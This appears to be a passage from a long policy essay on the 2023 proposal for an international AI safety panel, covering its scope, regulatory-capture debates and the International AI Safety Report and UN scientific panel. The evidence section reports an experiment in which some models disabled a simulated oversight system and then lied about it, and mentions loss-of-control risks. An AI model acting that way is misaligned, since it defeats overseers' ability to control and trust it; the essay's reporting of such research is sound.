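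A panel that studies only danger may also sound alarmist. Pouget and colleagues note that Ireland's representative on the advisory panel for the International AI Safety Report formally objected that the interim edition's tone was "excessively negative". The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake* similarly accuses the IPCC of stressing risks and playing down uncertainty and good news. But Pouget and colleagues also mention critics who think that political compromise makes the IPCC too optimistic. A panel that covered benefits as well as dangers would still face such complaints, though it would be easier to defend against the charge that it only looked for bad news.

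The panel's choice of questions also influences policy. If IPAIS reported every year on how well models can hack computers, and nobody published comparable findings on wrongful arrests caused by face recognition, a minister would find it easier to justify a law addressing the hacking than one addressing the arrests. Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* makes this argument about the UN scientific panel, warning that "Definitions structure policy", particularly in countries that may have no other assessment to consult.

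A broad mandate does not guarantee broad coverage. According to Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, the UN panel emphasized frontier AI and catastrophic risk and covered the harms of existing systems in much less depth. If that is fair, the choice of authors can narrow a report as much as its mandate can.

### Whether there was enough evidence to assess

Even someone who accepted that catastrophic risks matter most could doubt that a panel had anything to assess. Ho and colleagues had already pointed out how little research there was. Forecasts could not make up for this because experts disagreed so widely.

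A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A minority gave very high estimates, which raised the mean. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that answers ranged from 0% to 100%. IPCC authors can test climate models against past temperatures, but there are no past cases to test these estimates against.

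Predictions about timing were also unsteady. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date by which researchers gave an even chance of human-level AI moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Wording had a much larger effect. When the survey asked instead about the full automation of labour, the median moved by more than 69 years. If a panel had published a single date in 2023, that date would have reflected the wording of a question as much as the state of the science.

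By 2026 there was much more to assess, although the evidence was uneven. Bengio and colleagues describe solid evidence on harms from AI-generated media and on cybersecurity. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The evidence on dangers that depend on future abilities still comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. In one experiment, researchers told models to pursue a goal "at all costs", and some of the models disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about what they had done. This shows that such behaviour is possible, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use.

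Experts still disagree about loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain it only with extreme sacrifice, if at all. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem in time. Using evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems at that time could not cause a loss of control. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face fell far short of a loss of control, but it gave assessors a real case to study alongside the experiments.

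Bengio and colleagues treat thin evidence as a reason to assess these risks. Governments that act too early may adopt rules that don't work, and governments that wait for proof may act too late. This reasoning supports a panel that tells governments which claims rest on tests and which on argument. But Suleyman and Schmidt wanted "scientific consensus" on what AI could do and what was coming. In 2023, IPAIS might have reached consensus on what AI could do but not on what was coming.

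The evidence is also stronger for some present harms than for others. Computer Weekly reported that the 2025 edition of the safety report discussed the over-representation of English-speaking and Western cultures in training data, which researchers can examine directly. The effect on jobs is less clear. Bengio and colleagues cite studies from Denmark and the United States that found no effect on overall employment, and others that found falling employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI. The 2026 edition still covered jobs, although its scope was narrower and it no longer covered bias.

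The literature on AI risk has grown, but experts still disagree about which risks matter most. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated risks anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then change their answers. Each expert also chose three top concerns from a list of 24. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, at 26.8%. Power centralization, meaning the concentration of power and wealth in a few hands, got 23.5%.

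Their estimates of harm partly support the signatories. Without new safeguards, the experts put the chance of catastrophe within five years at about 21% each for dangerous AI capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks, compared with 18% for power centralization. With cost-effective safeguards, five risks remained above 10%, and IPAIS would have left three of them to others: environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralization. But a catastrophe could mean either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and the financial threshold is much easier to reach, which may have raised the scores of economic risks. Saeri and colleagues also caution that the figures summarize beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

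Experts can agree that a danger deserves attention but disagree about how it will develop. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. A few appointments from either group could therefore change the forecast of a small panel of frontier specialists.

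### What a narrow panel would be good for

A narrow scope suits a panel that gives early warning. A few specialists can explain within weeks what a new model can do and how good the evidence is, without first agreeing on the odds of human extinction. Governments that have frontier companies, or that expect attacks using those companies' products, would benefit most from such a panel.

A panel limited to safety and security risks is poorly suited to deciding which of AI's dangers deserves most attention. IPAIS could not have tested the claim that safety and security were the most urgent challenge, because it would not have studied the alternatives. It would also have struggled to represent countries with other main concerns. Pouget and colleagues therefore recommended two assessments, a fast one on advanced AI and a slower, broader one led by governments. The signatories could likewise have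 answered much of the criticism by saying who would do the broader assessment.

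## Were industry figures shaping their own oversight?

Suleyman and Amodei were shaping their own oversight in the plainest sense, since they helped write the principles of IPAIS, which would have studied the companies they ran. Their critics suspected something worse, regulatory capture, but people use that term for quite different things. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article, cites the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, whose definition covers every way special interests influence what the state does. Trade unions and charities routinely do this, so the definition is too broad to tell a harmful proposal from an ordinary one.

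Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, use a stricter test for capture, under which a policy must both go against the public interest and result from industry's influence on policymakers. Good advice from a company is therefore not capture, and neither is a bad law that no company wanted. Wei and colleagues add that most commentators on AI have in mind only one version of capture, which goes back to a 1971 article by the economist George Stigler and in which established firms welcome strict rules, such as licensing, because the rules keep new competitors out. But an industry can also capture policy by keeping rules weak or preventing them altogether.

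Some critics of IPAIS thought the proposal was meant to delay regulation, while others thought the panel would lead to too much of it.

### Did the op-ed ask governments to wait?

The accusation of delaying regulation comes mainly from one sentence in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, where Suleyman and Schmidt wanted to fix lawmakers' ignorance of AI "before we charge head first into over-regulating". Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the writer Fabio Chiusi were among those who objected. Nobody will ever understand AI completely, so a government that had to understand it before regulating could delay indefinitely.

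Read literally, the sentence is only a request that governments hold off on over-regulation, which nobody openly supports. The rest of the op-ed favours waiting more strongly. Suleyman and Schmidt described calls to "just regulate" as no less "simplistic" than calls to press on, and they mentioned no law that could go ahead in the meantime. But they did expect laws to come, writing that the panel would help "even before legal mechanisms come into play" and that "effective, sensible AI regulation" would be built on the knowledge and trust it provided.

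Companies' past conduct is a reason to be suspicious of their involvement in oversight. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that industries followed in the disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. Companies promoted biased research and then insisted that the evidence was too weak to act on. In 1965, for example, a cancer doctor told the US Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

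The comparison of IPAIS with the tobacco industry is only partly fair. Tobacco companies gained from keeping the science in doubt, whereas a working panel would have published what experts agreed on, including findings that companies disliked. The panel could have made inaction harder to excuse, or easier if it had reported every year that the evidence on some danger was still thin.

Casper and colleagues make a more precise criticism that does apply to the op-ed. They accept that governments need evidence, but argue that regulation should first aim to produce it, and that postponing transparency rules for lack of evidence is "counterproductive". Suleyman and Schmidt wanted to know which models existed, what they could do and who was using them. A law requiring companies to report this would have provided much of the information, and lawmakers could have passed it without first settling how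 dangerous AI is. Suleyman and Schmidt did not ask for such a law and relied on voluntary reporting.

The best reply to the charge is the August essay. Two months before the op-ed, Bremmer and Suleyman had called for binding law and wanted governments to prevent harms, because some might be irreversible. They also wanted developers to have to prove that their systems were safe "above some reasonable threshold". The tobacco industry took nearly the opposite position, leaving others to prove harm.

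The change in tone by October may have been partly due to the change of co-author. Marietje Schaake of Stanford University's Cyber Policy Center attributed to Schmidt the view that only companies are equipped to develop guardrails, in her Financial Times column *We need to keep CEOs away from AI regulation* (reposted by Today in the Markets). The other five signatories signed only the Carnegie summary, which does not warn about over-regulation. The charge of delay therefore applies to two of the seven, as far as it depends on that warning.

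Understanding AI before regulating it could also limit companies' influence over the rules. According to *Law Proofing the Future*, lawmakers who know they lack expertise turn to experts, and in technology those experts often work for the dominant companies. Regulating in haste can therefore let those companies capture the process. A panel that gave lawmakers another source of advice would reduce this danger, but only if it depended less on the companies than the lawmakers did.

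Schaake was not persuaded that lawmakers' ignorance of AI is a special problem. Lawmakers regulate farming, policing and medicines without being experts in them, and she thought AI's complexity should encourage them to take responsibility. She also wanted independent research and realistic risk assessments, so that a debate about new rules "would be based on facts", which is much of what Suleyman and Schmidt wanted from IPAIS. They disagreed about who should be in charge, and about whether governments should wait for companies to offer information or break what she called their "monopolies" on it.

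### Companies as signatories

The August essay would have given companies a larger part in making rules than either October text. Bremmer and Suleyman wanted technology companies to take part in international summits and be "signatories to any agreements on AI". They argued that governments neither understand nor control AI, so an arrangement that leaves out the companies with real power over it is "doomed to fail".

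They also argued that in earlier waves of technology, governments gave companies so much freedom that the companies overstepped, and regulators then reacted harshly. If developers took part from the start, they said, there would be less need for "costly and adversarial regulation" later. The industry's interest is easiest to see here, because a company has every reason to avoid adversarial regulation, but the public may sometimes be better off with it.

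Making companies sign has the advantage of speed. A treaty normally binds states, which then have to pass their own laws, and that can take years. A company that signs makes a public promise immediately, and Bremmer and Suleyman wanted companies to be "bound by" the rules as well as involved in making them. But a company that can sign can also refuse, or ask for changes in return for its signature. Governments don't normally need a bank's agreement before they outlaw money laundering. Schaake also used banking as a comparison, writing that nobody would take the head of JPMorgan seriously if he told Congress that finance was too complex for lawmakers and that banks should set their own rules on laundering.

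Bremmer and Suleyman did not propose that kind of self-regulation. Under their plan, companies would not have the same rights as states, some decisions would belong to governments alone, and states would always keep a final veto. Scientists, ethicists, trade unions and civil society groups would have seats too. They also warned governments to "guard against regulatory capture".

The veto lets a government stop a rule that companies have shaped in their own favour. But it doesn't help if companies argue a good rule down to almost nothing or prolong negotiations until everyone gives up, because then there is nothing to veto. The essay explains why governments should guard against capture but not how.

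None of this applied directly to IPAIS, which would have had no agreements to sign. Companies would have supplied information and some of the experts, which would have given them plenty of influence over the panel's account of the facts, but not over rules. The safeguards needed against that influence were mostly rules on conflicts of interest.

### Who decided what counted as a risk

Stephanie Hare, a researcher and broadcaster on technology, pointed out that all seven signatories were men. The group also had no trade unionist, no consumer or civil rights advocate and nobody who spoke for people whom AI had already harmed. The seven did not have to defend their choice of subject to anyone likely to disagree, though a broader group might have made the same choice.

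Civil society groups made a similar complaint about the Bletchley summit. In CDT's *Civil Society Communique* (2023), signatories including the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and Alondra Nelson objected to treating "a narrow section of the AI industry as the primary experts". They thought this could concentrate power further and lead to rules "not fit for purpose". They also acknowledged that the organisers had invited only a small subset of civil society, so the statement gave "the perspectives of a limited few".

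Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that companies calling for regulation "want regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety". PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn* dates the interview to 19 October 2023, the day the op-ed came out. LeCun was accusing leading AI companies in general, not IPAIS, and he thought premature rules would protect the biggest firms from competition. He blamed a "superiority complex" among companies that believed only they could develop AI safely.

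LeCun worked for a competitor of those companies. Meta released the weights of its models, the learned numbers that let others run a model themselves, and strict rules on powerful models might have made such releases harder. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some accusations of capture, particularly those from company representatives who stand to benefit, and cite LeCun as one example. His interest doesn't make him wrong, but it is as much a reason for caution as Suleyman's.

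The signatories seem to have set little of the agenda. Researchers and governments had discussed a panel since 2018, and von der Leyen had called for one a month before the op-ed. The British government had also already settled on the summit's emphasis on frontier AI. Links to industry don't fully explain the proposal's narrow subject either, since Ho and colleagues, who included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had designed a panel that would also study how AI could help poorer countries.

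The promise to protect corporate intellectual property is more likely to have come from industry. No other panel proposed that year made it a main principle. A group of Hare, Nelson and a few trade unionists would probably not have listed it among the first seven things a safety panel needs.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified to the US Senate in May 2023, had proposed an international agency for AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had told the senators that he agreed. But Marcus feared "rules that entrench the incumbents whilst doing too little for humanity", and he wanted scientists, ethicists and civil society involved. In *Two models of AI oversight*, he judged Altman at least partly sincere but argued that this made no difference, because other executives might not be and the rules would apply to all of them. The same reasoning applies to IPAIS. Even if all seven signatories meant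 well, their successors might not have, and by then appointments and funding would have mattered more than anyone's intentions in 2023.

### The free-market objection

Other critics feared that IPAIS would do too much. In *AI hysteria is out of control*, an article for the online magazine Spiked, Lewis described it as a panel "to regulate the technology". That is a misreading, since the op-ed said the panel would stay out of policy proposals and the Carnegie summary ruled out regulatory authority. But his larger point doesn't depend on it. He thought a panel would give official standing to the most frightening predictions and close down public debate, as he believes the IPCC has done on climate. He expected the discussion to move into "the private corridors of Big Tech and government agencies".

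This criticism describes the IPCC poorly, because the IPCC publishes its drafts along with the reviewers' comments and the authors' answers. It applies better to IPAIS, which might have had to base some conclusions on files that outsiders could not see.

Lewis also expected fear of AI to lead to licences, which would "lock in the advantages enjoyed by the existing tech giants". He was writing about policy fellows in Washington, not accusing Suleyman and Schmidt. By his account, the fellows were promoting licences for advanced AI while working in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. According to a Politico investigation he cites, an organisation with ties to leading AI firms paid their salaries.

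If a licence cost a hypothetical $20 million in tests and legal work, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.2% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with revenue of $40 million would spend half. The start-up might give up or sell itself to the larger company. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Jeremy Howard (2023) makes a broader argument, fearing that rules made in the name of safety will concentrate power in a few hands. He would rather support open-source models, which let more people find and counter threats.

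James Broughel, a senior fellow at the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, described a different route to licensing. He expected a panel to provide evaluations and forecasts at a minimum, but thought it could also come to approve frontier models before they went on sale. He saw the testing agreement that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had reached with eight companies at Bletchley as the foundation for such approval. Broughel's case was about groupthink and harm to innovation, and he did not argue that a panel would protect incumbents.

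There is some support for the fear that the panel would later gain regulatory power. The signatories wanted IPAIS to be only a fact-finding body "initially", and the August essay predicted licensing and product approval within a few years. But the IPCC has never gained the power to approve anything in more than three decades. If governments had wanted to license AI models, they would more likely have given the job to national regulators, who would have weighed the panel's reports alongside many other arguments.

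Big technology companies may also want licensing less than the theory assumes. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, says that they have often turned existing rules to their advantage "rather than seeking to erect new regulatory moats". It also warns that schools, lawyers and the health care industry could try to capture an AI regulator, because AI threatens their income.

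This objection and the charge of delay are hard to believe together, because delay helps companies that profit from having no rules, while licensing helps those that profit from strict ones. The op-ed's warning against over-regulation supports the charge of delay and counts against this objection, while the August essay's call for licensing does the reverse. They could both be true if a company wanted to wait now and help write strict rules later, when it could afford them and its rivals couldn't, or if it wanted light rules for itself and heavy ones for open models. But each of these is a further claim about what the authors planned and would need its own evidence.

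Jessica Melugin, also of CEI, argued in a Fox News opinion piece that China and the European Union would use seats on a global panel against American companies. Her evidence was a list of EU fines, including $888 million for Amazon in 2021 and $1.3 billion for Meta in 2023. On this view, IPAIS would have harmed the companies that other critics expected it to serve.

She also doubted that any small group could gather all the knowledge scattered among engineers, users and entrepreneurs. Economists call this the knowledge problem. It is a stronger argument against planning an industry than against describing one, which is all IPAIS would have done. But it is relevant to the panel's forecasts of where AI would be in three years.

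### What evidence would show capture

Wei and colleagues' test requires a policy to examine, but governments never set up IPAIS, so nobody can check whether its reports were lenient toward Inflection or Anthropic. If it had existed, fairly clear signs of industry influence would have included a government shelving a reporting law because the panel was still studying the question, the panel softening a finding after a company complained, or a licensing threshold that suited only the signatories' companies.

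The other half of the test is influence, and there is plenty of evidence of it. In January and February 2024, a few months after the proposal, Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 groups or individuals with expertise in AI policy. In 15 of the interviews, the experts named agenda-setting as a way industry influences American AI policy. They mentioned advocacy in 13 interviews, the capture of academics in ten, and the media and the status that policymakers grant to industry figures in seven each. The proposal appeared as an op-ed in the Financial Times two weeks before a summit, which made it both advocacy and an attempt to set the agenda, and the signatories' standing helped to get it noticed.

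Most of those experts did not think industry had captured American AI policy, although many were worried. Most were also more afraid of weak regulation, or none, than of strict rules that shut out newcomers, so their fears were closer to Strait's and Chiusi's than to Lewis's. Some described attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act, for example by raising the computing threshold above which a model counts as advanced.

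The study itself has a small tie to the IPAIS proposal. Wei was a fellow at RAND, whose president, Jason Matheny, had signed the proposal, and a RAND committee approved the interview protocol. This shows how connected people in this field are, but it is no reason to distrust the interviews, which included nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed US rules and requests for information about AI. They found little sign of the "information capture" that some scholars fear, in which companies gain control by sending regulators more technical material than anyone else can handle. In comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law.

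This is mildly reassuring, but companies may say more in private meetings than in public comments. The comments also contain citations, not the internal test results that IPAIS would have needed. The finding could even be bad news for a panel that relied on voluntary reporting, since it suggests that businesses offer little evidence when the government invites them to comment. Tran and colleagues also cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule can match what one group wants even if that group hasn't captured the regulator.

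Undisclosed interests would be easier to prove than capture, and the debate over AI policy has had several. Casper and colleagues found that a 2024 article calling for "science- and evidence-based AI policy" did not list ties between five of its seventeen authors and for-profit companies. One of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research. A note later added to the article acknowledged that several authors had unlisted affiliations but did not identify them. The Carnegie page's omission of Schmidt's investments is a similar fault, which one line of text would have fixed.

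### What the signatories asked for later

If IPAIS was a way of putting off regulation, its signatories would probably have resisted binding rules once governments proposed them. Their later record is mixed and varies by signatory.

Schmidt kept making the same proposal. After the Bletchley summit he told a Washington forum that an international body should "feed accurate information to policymakers" as a basis for regulation, according to CEI's *Ex Google CEO’s Call for UN Organization Focused on Artificial Intelligence*. In 2024 he, Zelikow, Cuéllar and Matheny wrote *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford. Its subtitle, *Threat Assessment and Coalition Defense*, reflects a shift in emphasis from a panel with members around the world to a group of allies. Neither of the two company heads was an author. A government-run security programme would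 not obviously spare the industry from scrutiny, although it could bring some companies a lot of government business.

Anthropic's conduct in California is the most useful evidence because it was responding to an actual bill. SB 1047, proposed in 2024, would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. Anthropic first asked legislators to weaken the state's power to act before harm had occurred. After legislators amended the bill, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it, and Casper and colleagues quote his demand for an approach "based on empirical evidence and science". A year later, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the state's transparency law for frontier developers.

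Anthropic backed SB 53 after SB 1047 was vetoed, which a company that only wanted delay would not have done. But it also got a weaker SB 1047 than legislators had first written, and SB 53 required less of developers than SB 1047 had. Whether that was capture depends on whether the original bill was better for the public, and people who have studied it closely still disagree.

In 2025 Anthropic reported a large cyberattack that relied on AI, and a US senator responded by calling for tougher regulation. LeCun then accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to frighten people into rules that would disadvantage open models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had also accused Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy "based on fear-mongering".

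The events of 2026 make it harder to say that Anthropic invented the danger. British government testers watched one of Anthropic's models complete a simulated network attack, and OpenAI's agents broke into a real company. But those who warn of a danger can still profit from the warning when it is true.

In September 2026 Amodei called for companies to pace the development of frontier AI. If Anthropic slowed down alone, it would lose customers, which a company trying to capture its regulators would be unlikely to want. If all the leading companies slowed down together, each would keep its position and face less competitive pressure from the others, and competition authorities are usually suspicious when rivals agree to do less. Much would depend on whether smaller developers had a say in the terms and whether outsiders could check that the leading companies were following them.

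OpenAI, which had nobody among the seven signatories, also proposed an international organisation for AI in 2026. A company gives up little by offering general support of this kind. Schaake recalled that a few days after Altman told Congress in 2023 that he welcomed regulation, he threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe over the EU's planned rules, then withdrew the threat when it was poorly received.

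Companies have cooperated most where they could set the terms. Anthropic and OpenAI have both let in outside evaluators, but each chose its own and negotiated what those evaluators could see. Both also signed the White House accord, which is voluntary. This fits the suspicion that industry figures want to shape their oversight much better than the suspicion that they want none.

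## What was set up instead, and how far does it match the proposal?

Governments never created IPAIS. British officials reportedly supported the idea but preferred to leave its details to the United Nations, and the Bletchley summit agreed only on a single expert report on the science of advanced AI. That became the International AI Safety Report, which has now had two full editions. The UN appointed its own scientific panel in February 2026. Both do some of what Suleyman and his co-signatories wanted, but neither has become the place where companies report what they know.

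### Did the proposal influence what followed?

On 26 October 2023, a week after the op-ed and a day before the Carnegie summary, Rishi Sunak said in a speech that he would propose a global panel of experts, inspired by the IPCC, to publish a report on the state of AI science. The countries and organisations at the summit would nominate its members. Suleyman and Schmidt may have persuaded him, but they may equally have known what British officials were planning and written in support of it, since a government rarely designs a policy for 28 countries in a week. Von der Leyen's call for a similar body in September could have prompted both the op-ed and the speech.

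Official accounts give other origins for the international report and the UN panel. The UK government's notice *International AI Safety Report* (2024), which explains how the report works, traces the report to the Bletchley summit. The UN panel came from a recommendation by the Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, according to the United Nations Information Center in Washington.

That advisory body is the clearest route by which a signatory could have influenced the UN. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, announced it on the day of Sunak's speech, and Bremmer was one of its 39 members. But Wendy Hall, Alondra Nelson and Marietje Schaake were also members, and each had doubts about either the narrow focus on safety or the industry's role in setting the agenda. The UN panel's broad mandate is closer to their views than to the summary Bremmer signed.

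The signatories have since had a small part in the safety report. The 2026 edition lists Cuéllar among its informal reviewers, and the Carnegie Endowment, RAND and Anthropic among the organisations that commented on a draft. Dozens of other people and organisations also reviewed or commented on it, so this suggests that the signatories took an interest in the report, but not that they shaped its design.

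### How the International AI Safety Report works

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report and has final responsibility for it. His co-writers on the 2026 edition came mostly from universities, think tanks and non-profits in Europe and North America. None listed a frontier model developer as their employer, but some of the non-profits work closely with developers. One writer is from Apollo Research, which has since agreed to place staff inside OpenAI.

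Governments have much less control over the text than they do at the IPCC. Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN nominated experts to an advisory panel, but Bengio and colleagues state that it gave "technical feedback only". The writers decide what goes in. Under the published procedures, they should work towards consensus and explain where and why experts disagree. If a difference remains, they can note the dissenting view, as they did with Ireland's complaint about the interim edition's tone.

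Outside specialists review early drafts. Senior advisers, the advisory panel, and representatives of industry and civil society then comment on a combined draft. Nelson and Schaake, two prominent critics from the 2023 debate, were senior advisers for 2026, so they had a chance to challenge the text before it was final.

Companies can also comment, and the 2026 edition lists 18 reviewers under industry, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology companies, appears under civil society. A list of names is less useful than the comments and answers that the IPCC publishes, because it doesn't show whether a company asked for a softer finding or got one.

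The British government does much of the work on the report. The UK AI Security Institute supplied nine of the fourteen people in the secretariat, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec with which Bengio is affiliated, supplied the other five. The Crown owns the copyright. The acknowledgements list no donors, so it is unclear what the report costs or how Britain and Canada divide the bill. There is no sign that British support has affected the findings, but a future British government could probably end the report in its present form by withdrawing its staff.

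The interim edition came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. Shorter updates followed that autumn, the first of them in October, on new capabilities and what they meant for risk. The second full edition came out in February 2026, before a summit in India, and there seems to have been no other edition or update by autumn 2026.

Regular editions let governments see how quickly AI is changing, one of the things Suleyman and Schmidt wanted to know. According to the 2026 edition, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Suleyman and Schmidt also asked where models might be in three years. The 2026 edition draws on work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to set out scenarios for AI up to 2030, which convey the uncertainty better than a single forecast would.

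The report covers the proposal's other questions less well because it synthesizes existing research. It can include models' technical specifications only as far as they have been published. It can give governments an estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, but not details of which organisations use them for what, unless a company or researcher has released the figures.

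### Why the work ended up in two places

By the summer of 2024, the safety report's first mandate was nearly over and the UN was moving towards a panel of its own. In July, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the Carnegie Endowment convened experts to discuss how the two efforts should fit together. In the resulting paper, published in August, Pouget and colleagues argued that no single institution could lead the world to scientific agreement on AI's risks. AI's effects are harder to measure and predict than those of climate change, and more closely tied to national strategic interests. A body fast enough to keep up with those effects would probably be too small to deal with the national interests involved.

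They recommended two assessments, one broad and the other narrower and faster. The UN could in theory run both, but they feared that the narrower report would then lose its speed and independence. The UN would therefore lead only the broad assessment, with governments deeply involved because governments are more likely to accept conclusions they helped produce. Independent scientists would write the narrower report every year.

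They suggested three possible hosts for the narrower report. The network of national AI safety institutes was a natural successor to the British effort, but its future was uncertain. The OECD had done similar work, but most of its members are rich countries. The International Science Council would be less politically contentious, but its funding would be less secure. They also recommended that the two projects share some advisers or staff but stay separate enough that neither slowed the other down.

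Five months earlier, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) had made a similar argument about AI governance as a whole. A "regime complex" is a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge of the others. It allows a small group of countries to act quickly on one problem while a larger group deals with another. The paper also warned that a country unhappy with one body can turn to a rival or set one up, and that nobody has the job of noticing gaps between the bodies.

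Governments built something fairly close to the division that Pouget and colleagues recommended, although this doesn't prove that anyone followed their advice. The safety report never moved to any of the three hosts. But its 2026 edition dropped bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier, and Bengio wrote in his foreword that this would help it complement the UN panel.

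The two bodies also share people. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, and two of its members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the safety report. This overlap should prevent needless contradictions and duplicated work, but it also means that the UN panel can't give ministers a fully independent second opinion on Bengio's report.

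### The UN scientific panel

The UN panel has 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates and appointed for three years. Anyone could answer the open call. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, Guterres recommended a list, and the General Assembly voted on it. Members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their countries. Under *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the General Assembly resolution that created the panel, no more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, so a company could in principle have two employees on the panel.

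The panel must produce a yearly report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts based on existing research, and can add shorter briefs on particular topics. Guterres told its first meeting that the mandate was "intentionally broad", according to the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. The mandate's one large exclusion is military AI. IPAIS was meant to focus on security, but the UN panel decided it could not cover even the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies where this concerns the military.

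Candidates had to disclose financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. This is more than the IPAIS signatories specified, but the resolution does not establish who reads the disclosures, whether the public can see them or when a member must step aside. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* points out that the IPCC's member governments decide its rules on such matters, whereas governments left the UN panel's procedures vague because they could not agree on them.

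The gap matters because four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to the same article. The plan by Morse and colleagues would have kept them off the main committee. The panel's first report lists members by country, so readers cannot tell from it who the four are. When the Assembly voted, Ukraine raised a different concern about a potential conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated.

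That first report, from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), came out in July 2026, about three months after the panel first met. The members held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. They cited evidence that had come too late for the safety report, including Anthropic's April documents on Claude Mythos Preview. But they left wider consultation with outside experts until after publication, whereas the safety report's outside reviewers see the text before it is published.

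The report is also a broader survey than IPAIS would have produced. It covers health, farming, schools, jobs, human rights and children's safety as well as cyberattacks and loss of control. Part of it describes who is building and using AI. For example, it cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15%, and that more than a billion people use conversational AI every week. The report relies on published estimates for these figures because the panel cannot make companies supply their own.

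Members signed up to a "broad consensus", so none of them has to endorse every point. Researchers at Umeå University, writing for Tech Policy Press, objected that the wording hides the disagreements the panel was supposed to document. They also found it inconsistent that the panel warned about developers assessing their own systems but relied heavily on evidence from developers or people close to them. One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, had served on the advisory body that recommended the panel, so she does not oppose the idea.

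The critics' main complaint is about funding and conflicts of interest. The governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund paid for or supported the panel's work, but the report does not give the amounts or any conditions. The panel also has not published its members' declarations of interests. The critics want it to follow the European Medicines Agency, which publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and to set up a standing committee on conflicts of interest. They do not claim that anyone has captured the panel.

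The panel is meant to describe options without prescribing them, and mostly does. It came close to prescribing one when it called for regular dialogue between developers, governments and scientists and described a UN platform as "one promising option" for hosting it. Even a mild recommendation of the UN by a UN panel strengthens the case of people who think the organisation is extending its reach.

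The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI without a vote in August 2025, but the United States asked for a recorded vote on the members in February 2026 and voted no. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* gives the result as 117 to 2, with Paraguay also voting no and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate called the panel an "overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She also said that her government would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained that the selection was not transparent, the Inquirer reported.

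The panel has no authority over AI, so the objection to ceding authority to it is mistaken. The complaint about selection is harder to dismiss when the members' interests are not public. Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, still serve on the panel. In practice, the US position matters most for the panel's access to information, because American companies build many of the systems it has to assess and have little reason to share their files with a body their own government opposes.

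The panel's future is also uncertain. Its next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in New York in May 2027. The Assembly may then decide, in a review at its eighty-second session, whether to continue the panel's terms of reference. That session begins in September 2027, well before the members' terms end in February 2029.
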